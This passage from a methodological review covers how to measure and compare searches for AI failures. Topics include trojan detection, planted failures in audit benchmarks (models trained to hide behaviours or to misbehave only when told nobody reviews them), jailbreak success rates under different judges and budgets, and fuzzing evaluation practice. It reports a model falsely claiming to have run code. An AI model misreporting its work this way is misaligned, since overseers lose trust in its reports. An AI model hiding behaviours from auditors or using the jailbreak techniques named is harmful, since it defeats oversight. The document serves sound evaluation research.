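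These searches succeeded almost completely at making a model produce dangerous commands, but failed to identify which ordinary sentence would produce one for an unsuspecting user. Entrants also had advantages that a real tester would lack, including the exact list of harmful outputs and a copy of the model from before the trojans were planted.

Detecting that a model contains a trojan can be much easier than recovering its trigger. According to *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026), two teams perfectly separated models with trojans from clean ones in a 2024 round on language models. Their methods reconstruct a possible trigger and work best when it is small and consistent. They can work poorly when several triggers lead to the same output, as they did in the 2023 challenge.

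### Are planted failures realistic?

Planted failures may be too easy to find. Training a model on thousands of examples of one behaviour can leave traces in its internal activity that a failure arising gradually in ordinary training would not. They may also be too hard to find when the model has been trained not to admit to them, since few natural failures come with such training.

AuditBench's results depend heavily on how the models were trained. The 58.0% for scaffolded text completion is the average of about 85% on document-trained models and 31% on conversation-trained ones. The tool has a model continue raw text, which closely resembles training on documents, so scores on the benchmark partly reflect how well a tool matches the way the researchers planted the behaviour.

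The ranking of tools changed too. On document-trained models whose failures were hidden by supervised fine-tuning, tools that read or alter internal activity raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. When the failures were hidden by KTO instead, the same tools did 3.5 to 3.8 percentage points worse than chat alone. On conversation-trained models with failures hidden by KTO, nine of the 12 extra tools did worse than chat, and none beat it by more than 2.1 points. A team that tested only one type of model could reasonably have recommended a tool that would hurt its search on another type.

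Detection rates can differ even between models that show a behaviour about equally often. In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) planted three harmless habits in small models, such as mentioning submarines in military discussions. They adjusted seven training methods so that each habit appeared about equally often. One tool that describes a model's internal activity in words identified the habit 41.1% of the time on average, but only 16.3% of the time in models that had learned it from another model's outputs.

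Blending the habit into a model's original training also tended to make it harder to detect, which supports the concern that the usual planted failures are too easy to find. But the ranking of training methods by how hard they made the habit to detect changed with the habit and the base model, so researchers cannot apply a standard correction to recall. The study's models had about a billion parameters, and it tested only tools with access to a model's internal activity, so it is weaker evidence about searches that only send prompts.

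Planting a behaviour in a model sometimes fails. In *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026) screened 13 of AuditBench's smaller models, which are based on Qwen3-14B. Only seven clearly showed their planted behaviour in a preregistered check. If a search identified five of those seven and none of the others, its recall would be 71% on the models that passed but 38% on all 13. However, the Llama models used for AuditBench's main results all showed their planted behaviour more often than the original Llama did.

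Planting failures in a model can also add unintended ones. In an early version of AuditBench, an error in the training data made some KTO models continue past the end of their response and invent the user's reply. Sheshadri and colleagues found this in 20.3% of the transcripts they checked, almost all from KTO models. They corrected the data, retrained the affected models and repeated every experiment. Without the correction, a filter that favoured bizarre transcripts could have selected mostly transcripts with invented replies.

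*How to train your model organism* (2026) proposes testing for side effects of planting a failure by checking whether a classifier can distinguish the altered model's reasoning from the original's. An accuracy of 50%, no better than guessing, would mean that the classifier could not detect any change in the reasoning. *Did you lie?* (2026) reviewed seven families of models with planted behaviours and found limited evidence that most of them held the beliefs their behaviour implied. A lie detector could fail on a model that lacks those beliefs because the model would not be lying.

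Researchers can check their results on failures they did not plant. *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (2026) uses Chinese models that withhold or falsify facts on politically sensitive topics, with 90 questions whose true answers are known. Kane and colleagues used a behaviour from the WeirdChat search, in which Qwen3.6-35B-A3B claims to have run code when it has not. They trained a small part of the model on examples of this behaviour, expecting the model to learn a behaviour faster if it already had the tendency.

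Training 5% of the adjustable parameters brought the model to 64% of the score it got from training all of them. For angry outbursts and for recommending hard drugs, which the earlier search had not found in this model, it reached 0%. These results suggest that the method also works on natural failures, but it requires examples of the behaviour and access to the model's weights. The only evidence that the two comparison behaviours are absent is that the earlier search did not find them.

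For rare failures, the larger problem is that most planted behaviours are common once a tester raises the right subject, so high recall on them gives almost no evidence that an agent can find rare ones. An agent that sends 50 suitable probes has a 99.5% chance of seeing a behaviour that appears in 10% of responses, but only a 0.5% chance of seeing one that appears in 1 in 10,000.

Kane and colleagues also built five models that misbehaved only when the system prompt said that nobody would review their responses. They tried ten standard attacks on these models and on five harmless counterparts, with 100 responses per attack. The attacks produced the bad behaviour about equally often in both groups, so the results did not show which models had the planted failure.

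## Comparing search methods at equal cost

Researchers can measure a search method's recall on a model with known failures, but a recall of 40% does not show whether the method is good, because another method might find 60% for the same money. To show that one method is better than another, researchers have to run both on the same goals, with the same target-model settings and the same judge, and allow both the same number of attempts or, better, the same total cost. Published comparisons often break at least one of these conditions.

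### Equal numbers of attempts

Suppose one method causes a failure in 2% of independent attempts and another in 10%. A paper that gives the weaker method 50 attempts per goal and the stronger one a single attempt will report success rates of 64% and 10%. The table shows the chance of at least one success:

| | 1 attempt | 10 attempts | 50 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Method that succeeds 2% of the time | 2% | 18% | 64% |
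| Method that succeeds 10% of the time | 10% | 65% | 99.5% |

With equal attempts, the stronger method wins in every column, and it needs only ten attempts to match the weaker one's 50.

Chouldechova and colleagues treat an attack success rate as an estimate of an underlying probability. They argue that two rates are comparable if it makes sense to compare the underlying probabilities (*conceptual coherence*) and each rate estimates its probability accurately (*measurement validity*). Comparing the best of 50 attempts with a single attempt fails the first condition, as would comparing two-year survival on a new drug with three-year survival on the old one in a medical trial. Collecting more data would not fix either comparison.

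The published comparison that Chouldechova and colleagues re-examined had this fault, since it used 392 responses per goal for one method and one for the other. That study had also concluded that certain sampling settings make a model more vulnerable. Chouldechova and colleagues reran the experiment on two Llama 2 models, with 49 responses per request at each setting. The success rate for single responses stayed near 20% at almost every setting, but the share of requests with at least one success in 49 responses rose with the temperature, which controls how random the model's choice of words is.

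Those two results are compatible because a higher temperature spread the successes over more requests. An average success rate of 20% could mean that half the requests succeed 40% of the time and the rest never do, in which case 49 responses per request will include a success for half the requests. If every request instead succeeds 20% of the time, 49 responses will include a success for nearly all of them.

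### The same judge can favour one model

Using one judge for every target model does not guarantee a fair comparison, because the judge may make different mistakes on different models. If α is the true success rate, the expected measured rate is

α × sensitivity + (1 − α) × false-positive rate.

In an example from Chouldechova and colleagues, two models both have a true success rate of 50%, and the judge is right about 80% of the outputs of each. The measured rates are nevertheless 60% and 46%. The formula gives these figures if the judge has the following error rates:

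| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| True success rate | 50% | 50% |
| Sensitivity | 76% | 90% |
| False-positive rate | 16% | 30% |
| Judge's accuracy | 80% | 80% |
| Measured success rate | 46% | 60% |

Model B looks less safe only because the judge flags its outputs more readily. Similarly, a search method can appear to find more failures than it does if it tends to produce garbled text that the judge misclassifies as harmful. Chouldechova and colleagues therefore recommend reporting the judge's error rates separately for each target model and each method.

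The choice of test requests can also make a comparison misleading. One widely used comparison of 17 jailbreaks relied on 160 requests meant to violate large AI companies' usage policies. Chouldechova and colleagues read the ten requests about political activities and judged that answering only one would clearly violate OpenAI's policy, while seven were borderline and two were plainly acceptable. A method that gets answers to borderline or acceptable requests scores well without finding anything dangerous.

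### Counting the whole cost

Two searches that send the target model equally many inputs can differ greatly in cost, because a guided search may also pay to write inputs, score candidates and train the searcher. In the following example, one response from the target model costs one unit, and each method has 1,500 units to spend:

| | Random testing | Guided search |
|---|---|---|
| Target model's response | 1 | 1 |
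| Judging | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Writing the input | 0 | 1 |
| Proxy scoring of candidates | 0 | 0.5 |
| Total per test | 1.5 | 3 |
| Training the searcher | 0 | 300 |
| Tests within the budget | 1,000 | 400 |
| Failures per test | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 500 |
| Chance of at least one failure | 63% | 55% |

The guided search doubles the failure rate per test and would have an 86% chance of finding a failure in 1,000 tests, but at equal cost it is less likely to find one than random testing. If the team can reuse the trained searcher on ten target models, each model's share of the training cost falls to 30 units, and the chance at equal cost rises to about 62%. Whether training is worthwhile can depend on how often the team will reuse the searcher.

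Reports on jailbreaks often compare methods without giving them equal resources. *REPRO*, for example, compares methods that had different query budgets, so a difference in success rate reflects both the method and its budget. Schloegel, Bars and colleagues (2024) also found unequal resources in eight of the 150 fuzzing papers they reviewed in *SoK*. In four of these, the new tool's preprocessing time did not count towards its time limit.

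### A benchmark whose ranking reversed

Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, measured how much such choices matter. In this study from October 2026, they ran eight attacks on three small open-weight models with the same 50 harmful requests, and judged the results in three ways. Keyword matching counts any response without a listed refusal phrase as a success. The second procedure uses a classifier trained on human preferences between responses. In the third, the language model Qwen3-30B scores whether a response refuses, and how specific and convincing it is. The table gives average success rates over the three models, in per cent, for four of the attacks and for the unchanged requests:

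| Attack | Keyword matching | Trained classifier | Qwen3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translation into less common languages | 96.0 | 62.7 | 2.7 |
| Repeated rewriting | 88.0 | 15.3 | 22.7 |
| Fictional scenario | 66.0 | 0 | 37.3 |
| Persuasion | 62.0 | 6.7 | 52.7 |
| Unchanged requests | 12.7 | 1.3 | 8.0 |

Translation ranked first of the eight attacks under keyword matching and the classifier, but last under Qwen3. Much of the gap arose because the model often just translated the request back into English, as it did in 31 of the 50 final responses reviewed from one model. Those responses contain no refusal, but they don't provide what was requested. The classifier rejected every fictional scenario, while Qwen3 accepted more than a third, so no procedure was the strictest for every attack.

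The researchers then changed the number of attempts for two attacks on one model, Vicuna-7B. Originally, the fictional scenario attack used one response per request and succeeded on 32% of requests, while the rewriting attack used five parallel searches of up to five rounds each and succeeded on 64%. With five responses per request, the scenario attack's success rate rose to 66%. With a single search of up to five rounds, the rewriting attack's rate fell to 16%.

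This reversal is too large to be explained by the choice of 50 requests, although chance could easily produce a 15-point difference in a sample that size. But Nguyen and colleagues did not repeat the runs and do not claim statistical significance. They also point out that rewriting was cut from five starting points to one as well as losing most of its attempts, so the number of attempts may not explain the whole drop.

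The simple formula for repeated attempts overestimates the scenario's improvement. If every request had a 32% chance of success per attempt, five responses would have succeeded on 85% of requests, but they succeeded on only 66%. Some requests are much harder than others, and extra attempts on those rarely succeed. Researchers therefore need to measure success at each budget instead of calculating it from the single-attempt rate.

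Even the revised comparison did not equalise compute, because rewriting needs extra model calls to rephrase each prompt and check for refusals. The differences were larger in the main benchmark. Two attacks each took one response per request, but one first ran 250 optimisation steps with 512 candidates each (about 128,000 in total), while the other did no optimisation.

### Repeating the search

A search that makes random choices can find different failures each time. Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, ran an evolutionary search three times against Vicuna-7B with no safeguards, using the same 100 harmful requests but different random seeds. For each pair of runs, they measured the correlation between which requests succeeded in one and which succeeded in the other. A correlation of 1 would mean that the same requests succeeded in both runs, and 0 would mean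 no more overlap than chance. The three pairs had correlations of 0.56, 0.64 and 0.66, averaging 0.62.

The average success rate was 74%. If two runs both have that rate and their results have a correlation of 0.62, then out of 100 requests, about 67 succeed in both runs, 19 succeed in neither, and 14 or 15 succeed in only one. Each run therefore finds about seven failures that the other misses, which a report of the success rate alone would not show.

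To see how much of the variation came from the grader, Alotaibi and Ahmed had it judge the same responses again. The two sets of labels had an average correlation of 0.93 across the undefended and safeguarded versions of the model, so most of the variation came from the search. Consistent labels can still be wrong, and on a sample weighted towards difficult responses, the grader identified only 69% of those that a human annotator considered harmful.

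The computer system also added some variation. When the researchers sent the same prompts again, 6.3% of the responses changed, even though the model always chose its most probable next word. If two words are almost equally probable, which one ranks higher can depend on which prompts the computer processes together. Fixing the random seed therefore does not make a search fully repeatable.

Fuzzing campaigns can vary even more. In *Robustness-Aware Evaluation and Enhancement of Mutation-Based Fuzzing for Bug Discovery*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) ran the same fuzzer on a PDF reader 20 times, for 23 hours each time, and found between 1 and 13 distinct bug signatures per run.

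### Rules from fuzzing

Fuzzing researchers have argued about fair comparison for longer than red teamers have. *Evaluating Fuzz Testing* (Klees, Ruef and colleagues, 2018) reviewed 32 papers and found a problem in every evaluation. Seventeen of the papers did not mention how many times each fuzzer was run. Klees and colleagues then compared AFL with AFLFast, a refinement of AFL, usually with at least 30 runs of 24 hours per setting.

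On one program, a single run of AFL found about 1,200 crashing inputs and a single run of AFLFast found about 800. The medians over 30 runs were about 400 for AFL and 1,250 for AFLFast, so comparing only the two single runs would have wrongly suggested that AFL typically finds more crashing inputs.

The length of the runs also mattered. On the same program with different starting inputs, AFLFast found a median of four crashes after six hours, and AFL found none. After 24 hours, AFL led 14 to 8. Both differences were statistically significant, so more six-hour runs would only have made researchers more confident in a ranking that had reversed by 24 hours.

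The starting inputs could also remove an advantage. When both fuzzers started from an empty file, AFLFast found a median of 1,239 crashes in this program, against 448 for the other fuzzer. When they started from a small valid file, the medians were 24 and 23.

Klees and colleagues used these experiments to derive rules that later reviews have mostly kept. They recommended running each fuzzer many times, for at least 24 hours each time, trying several sets of starting inputs, plotting the results over time, using a statistical test, and counting known bugs instead of crashes. Six years later, Schloegel and colleagues found that 63% of the papers they reviewed used no statistical test and 73% gave no measure of uncertainty.

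Some of the papers that used a statistical test had too few runs for any result to be significant. The usual test ranks the results of both methods together. With three runs per method, there are 20 ways to divide the ranks between the methods, and two of them separate the methods completely. Complete separation therefore has a 10% probability by chance, so no result can reach the usual 5% threshold. Schloegel and colleagues recommend at least ten runs, and many more when the difference is small.

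*Evaluating Feedback-Driven Black-Box Processes via Stochastic Modeling and Simulation* (2026) reached the same conclusions about which fuzzers performed better with five runs as with 20, although it warns that runs that are too short weaken the claims. Liu and colleagues, who wanted to measure how much a fuzzer varies as well as which one is better, suggest more than 20 runs of over 12 hours. The right number of runs depends on the size of the difference and on the question, so researchers can't choose it by convention alone.

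A comparison also needs several targets, even if it repeats the searches many times on one. AFLFast had a clear advantage on one family of programs but no significant advantage on two image and video programs. Which search finds harmful behaviour more often can also depend on the target. When Alotaibi and Ahmed added a guard classifier to Vicuna-7B, their evolutionary search succeeded in only 3% of attempts. An attacking model that rewrote its own prompts succeeded far less often overall, but it got past the guard 19% of the time with a thirtieth of the search budget.

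### Counting known bugs

Fuzzing researchers prefer to count known bugs because crash counts can greatly overstate the number of bugs found. Klees and colleagues traced about 57,000 crashing inputs, all of which AFL had counted as unique, to nine bugs. More than half came from one bug, and only two came from another. AFLFast found significantly more of these crashes than AFL, but not significantly more bugs. A red team that counts successful prompts similarly risks counting the same failure many times.

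*The Impact of Magma* (Hazimeh, Herrera and colleagues, 2026) describes Magma, a benchmark that takes real bugs developers had fixed and puts them back into current software. It records separately whether a fuzzer *reaches* the faulty code, *triggers* the fault, and *detects* that something went wrong. In 24-hour campaigns on the latest version, three fuzzers together reached 77 of 127 bugs and triggered 43. The best one triggered 40 and the others 28 and 10, so the other two added only three bugs to the best one's total.

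The same distinctions would help when comparing searches for failures in a language model. A search may never try the right kind of input, it may try one without getting the harmful response, or it may get the response but the judge misses it. Each problem needs a different fix, and a single recall figure does not show which fix is needed.

### What each measure leaves out

Suppose researchers plant ten kinds of failure in a model, with severities from 1 to 10, and run three searches of 100 tests each. Search P finds two kinds of mild failure, at tests 2 and 5, and then keeps producing variants of them. Search Q finds nothing until test 60 but then finds six kinds. Search R finds three kinds, at tests 40, 80 and 95, and one of them is the most severe.

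| Measure | P | Q | R | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success rate per test | **40%** | 12% | 3% | Whether the failures are different or serious |
| Success@50 | **Yes** | No | **Yes** | Everything after the first success |
| Tests to first failure | **2** | 60 | 40 | Everything after the first success |
| Area under the discovery curve | **193** | 140 | 85 | Whether a slow search ends up ahead |
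| Distinct kinds of failure | 2 | **6** | 3 | Severity, and how many kinds remain |
| Recall | 20% | **60%** | 30% | Severity, and failures nobody planted |
| Worst severity | 4 | 7 | **10** | Everything except one result |

Success@K is normally the share of many goals that a search reaches, but here the only goal is to find any failure, so the result is yes or no. The discovery curve shows how many kinds of failure the search has found after each test. To calculate the area under the curve, researchers count the tests that remained after the search found each kind and add up these counts. Search P scores 98 + 95 = 193. Klees and colleagues note that this measure can rank a steady search that finds five crashes above one that finds ten at the last moment, so they recommend showing the curve itself.

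The number of tests to the first failure is undefined for a run that finds none, and leaving such runs out favours unreliable methods. A search that finds a failure after 100 tests in half its runs and never in the others would average 100 over its successful runs, and so look faster than a search that always succeeds after 150. *FirmReBugger* (2026), a benchmark for fuzzing the software built into devices, instead uses survival curves, which show the share of runs that have not yet found a given bug at each point in time.

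It also measures how consistently a fuzzer finds the same bugs in ten runs. Consistency matters because counting the distinct bugs found across all runs can make an erratic search look better. If one search finds the same ten bugs in every run and another finds 20 bugs but each in only one run, the erratic search has twice the total. A team that can do only one run would find ten bugs with the consistent search and two, on average, with the erratic one.

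Testing only the best version of an attack can also understate how vulnerable a model is. *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough* (2026) found that other versions of the same attack exposed vulnerable prompts that the best version missed. If two versions each succeed on 40 of 100 goals, together they may succeed on anywhere from 40 to 80, depending on how many goals they share. Reporting which goals each version reached, as well as the highest success rate, would let readers work out the combined total.

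### The random baseline

Repeating the original requests can be a strong baseline. Chouldechova and colleagues sent 160 unchanged requests to Llama 2 7B 50 times each at a high temperature, and 83% of the requests produced at least one response that the judge counted as a success. In an earlier comparison with about 50 attempts per request, the best of 17 jailbreaks had scored 88% on the same model, and most had scored below 60%. The judges were not identical, so the 5-point gap means little, but the baseline clearly rivalled sophisticated attacks. The baseline is usually run with only one attempt per request, and in that form it had scored 31%.

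Nguyen and colleagues obtained a similar result with an ordinary temperature setting. None of their 50 unchanged requests succeeded on Llama 2 with one response each. With 100 responses each, half succeeded when graded by Qwen3, and about 42% did in an informal manual check.

A baseline can also isolate the effect of the part of a method that is supposed to help. Schloegel and colleagues re-examined an award-winning fuzzer that learns which changes to make to its inputs. They replaced the learning with random choices, kept everything else the same, and found no significant difference in how much code the fuzzer reached.

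Guided searches can outperform independent runs on the same budget. Liu and colleagues made fuzzers branch into several copies whenever they found a bug, and counted every copy towards the budget. With the same computing time, this method found more distinct bugs than independent runs did in 53 of 70 combinations of fuzzer and program. Concentrating on past failures evidently works well when bugs are clustered, but the result doesn't show how well it finds severe failures outside those clusters.

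### What a report should state

A reader can judge a comparison between search methods only if the report gives at least the following:

- the goals, how the researchers chose them, and what counts as a failure
- the target model's version, system prompt and sampling settings
- the judge, its error rates for each model and method, and whether it also steered the search
- the attempts allowed per goal, the stopping rule, and how several attempts become one result
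- the full cost of each method, including writing inputs, proxy scoring, judging, training and any tuning on the target model
- the number of complete campaigns and how much their results varied
- success at several budgets, the number of distinct failures, the worst severity, and recall where the failures are known
- the results of a random search with the same goals, settings, judge and total cost

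The random baseline should match the method under test. If the method chooses from a pool, the baseline should draw inputs from that pool at random. If the method rewrites requests, researchers need two baselines, one that sends the original requests repeatedly and one that rewrites them without feedback.
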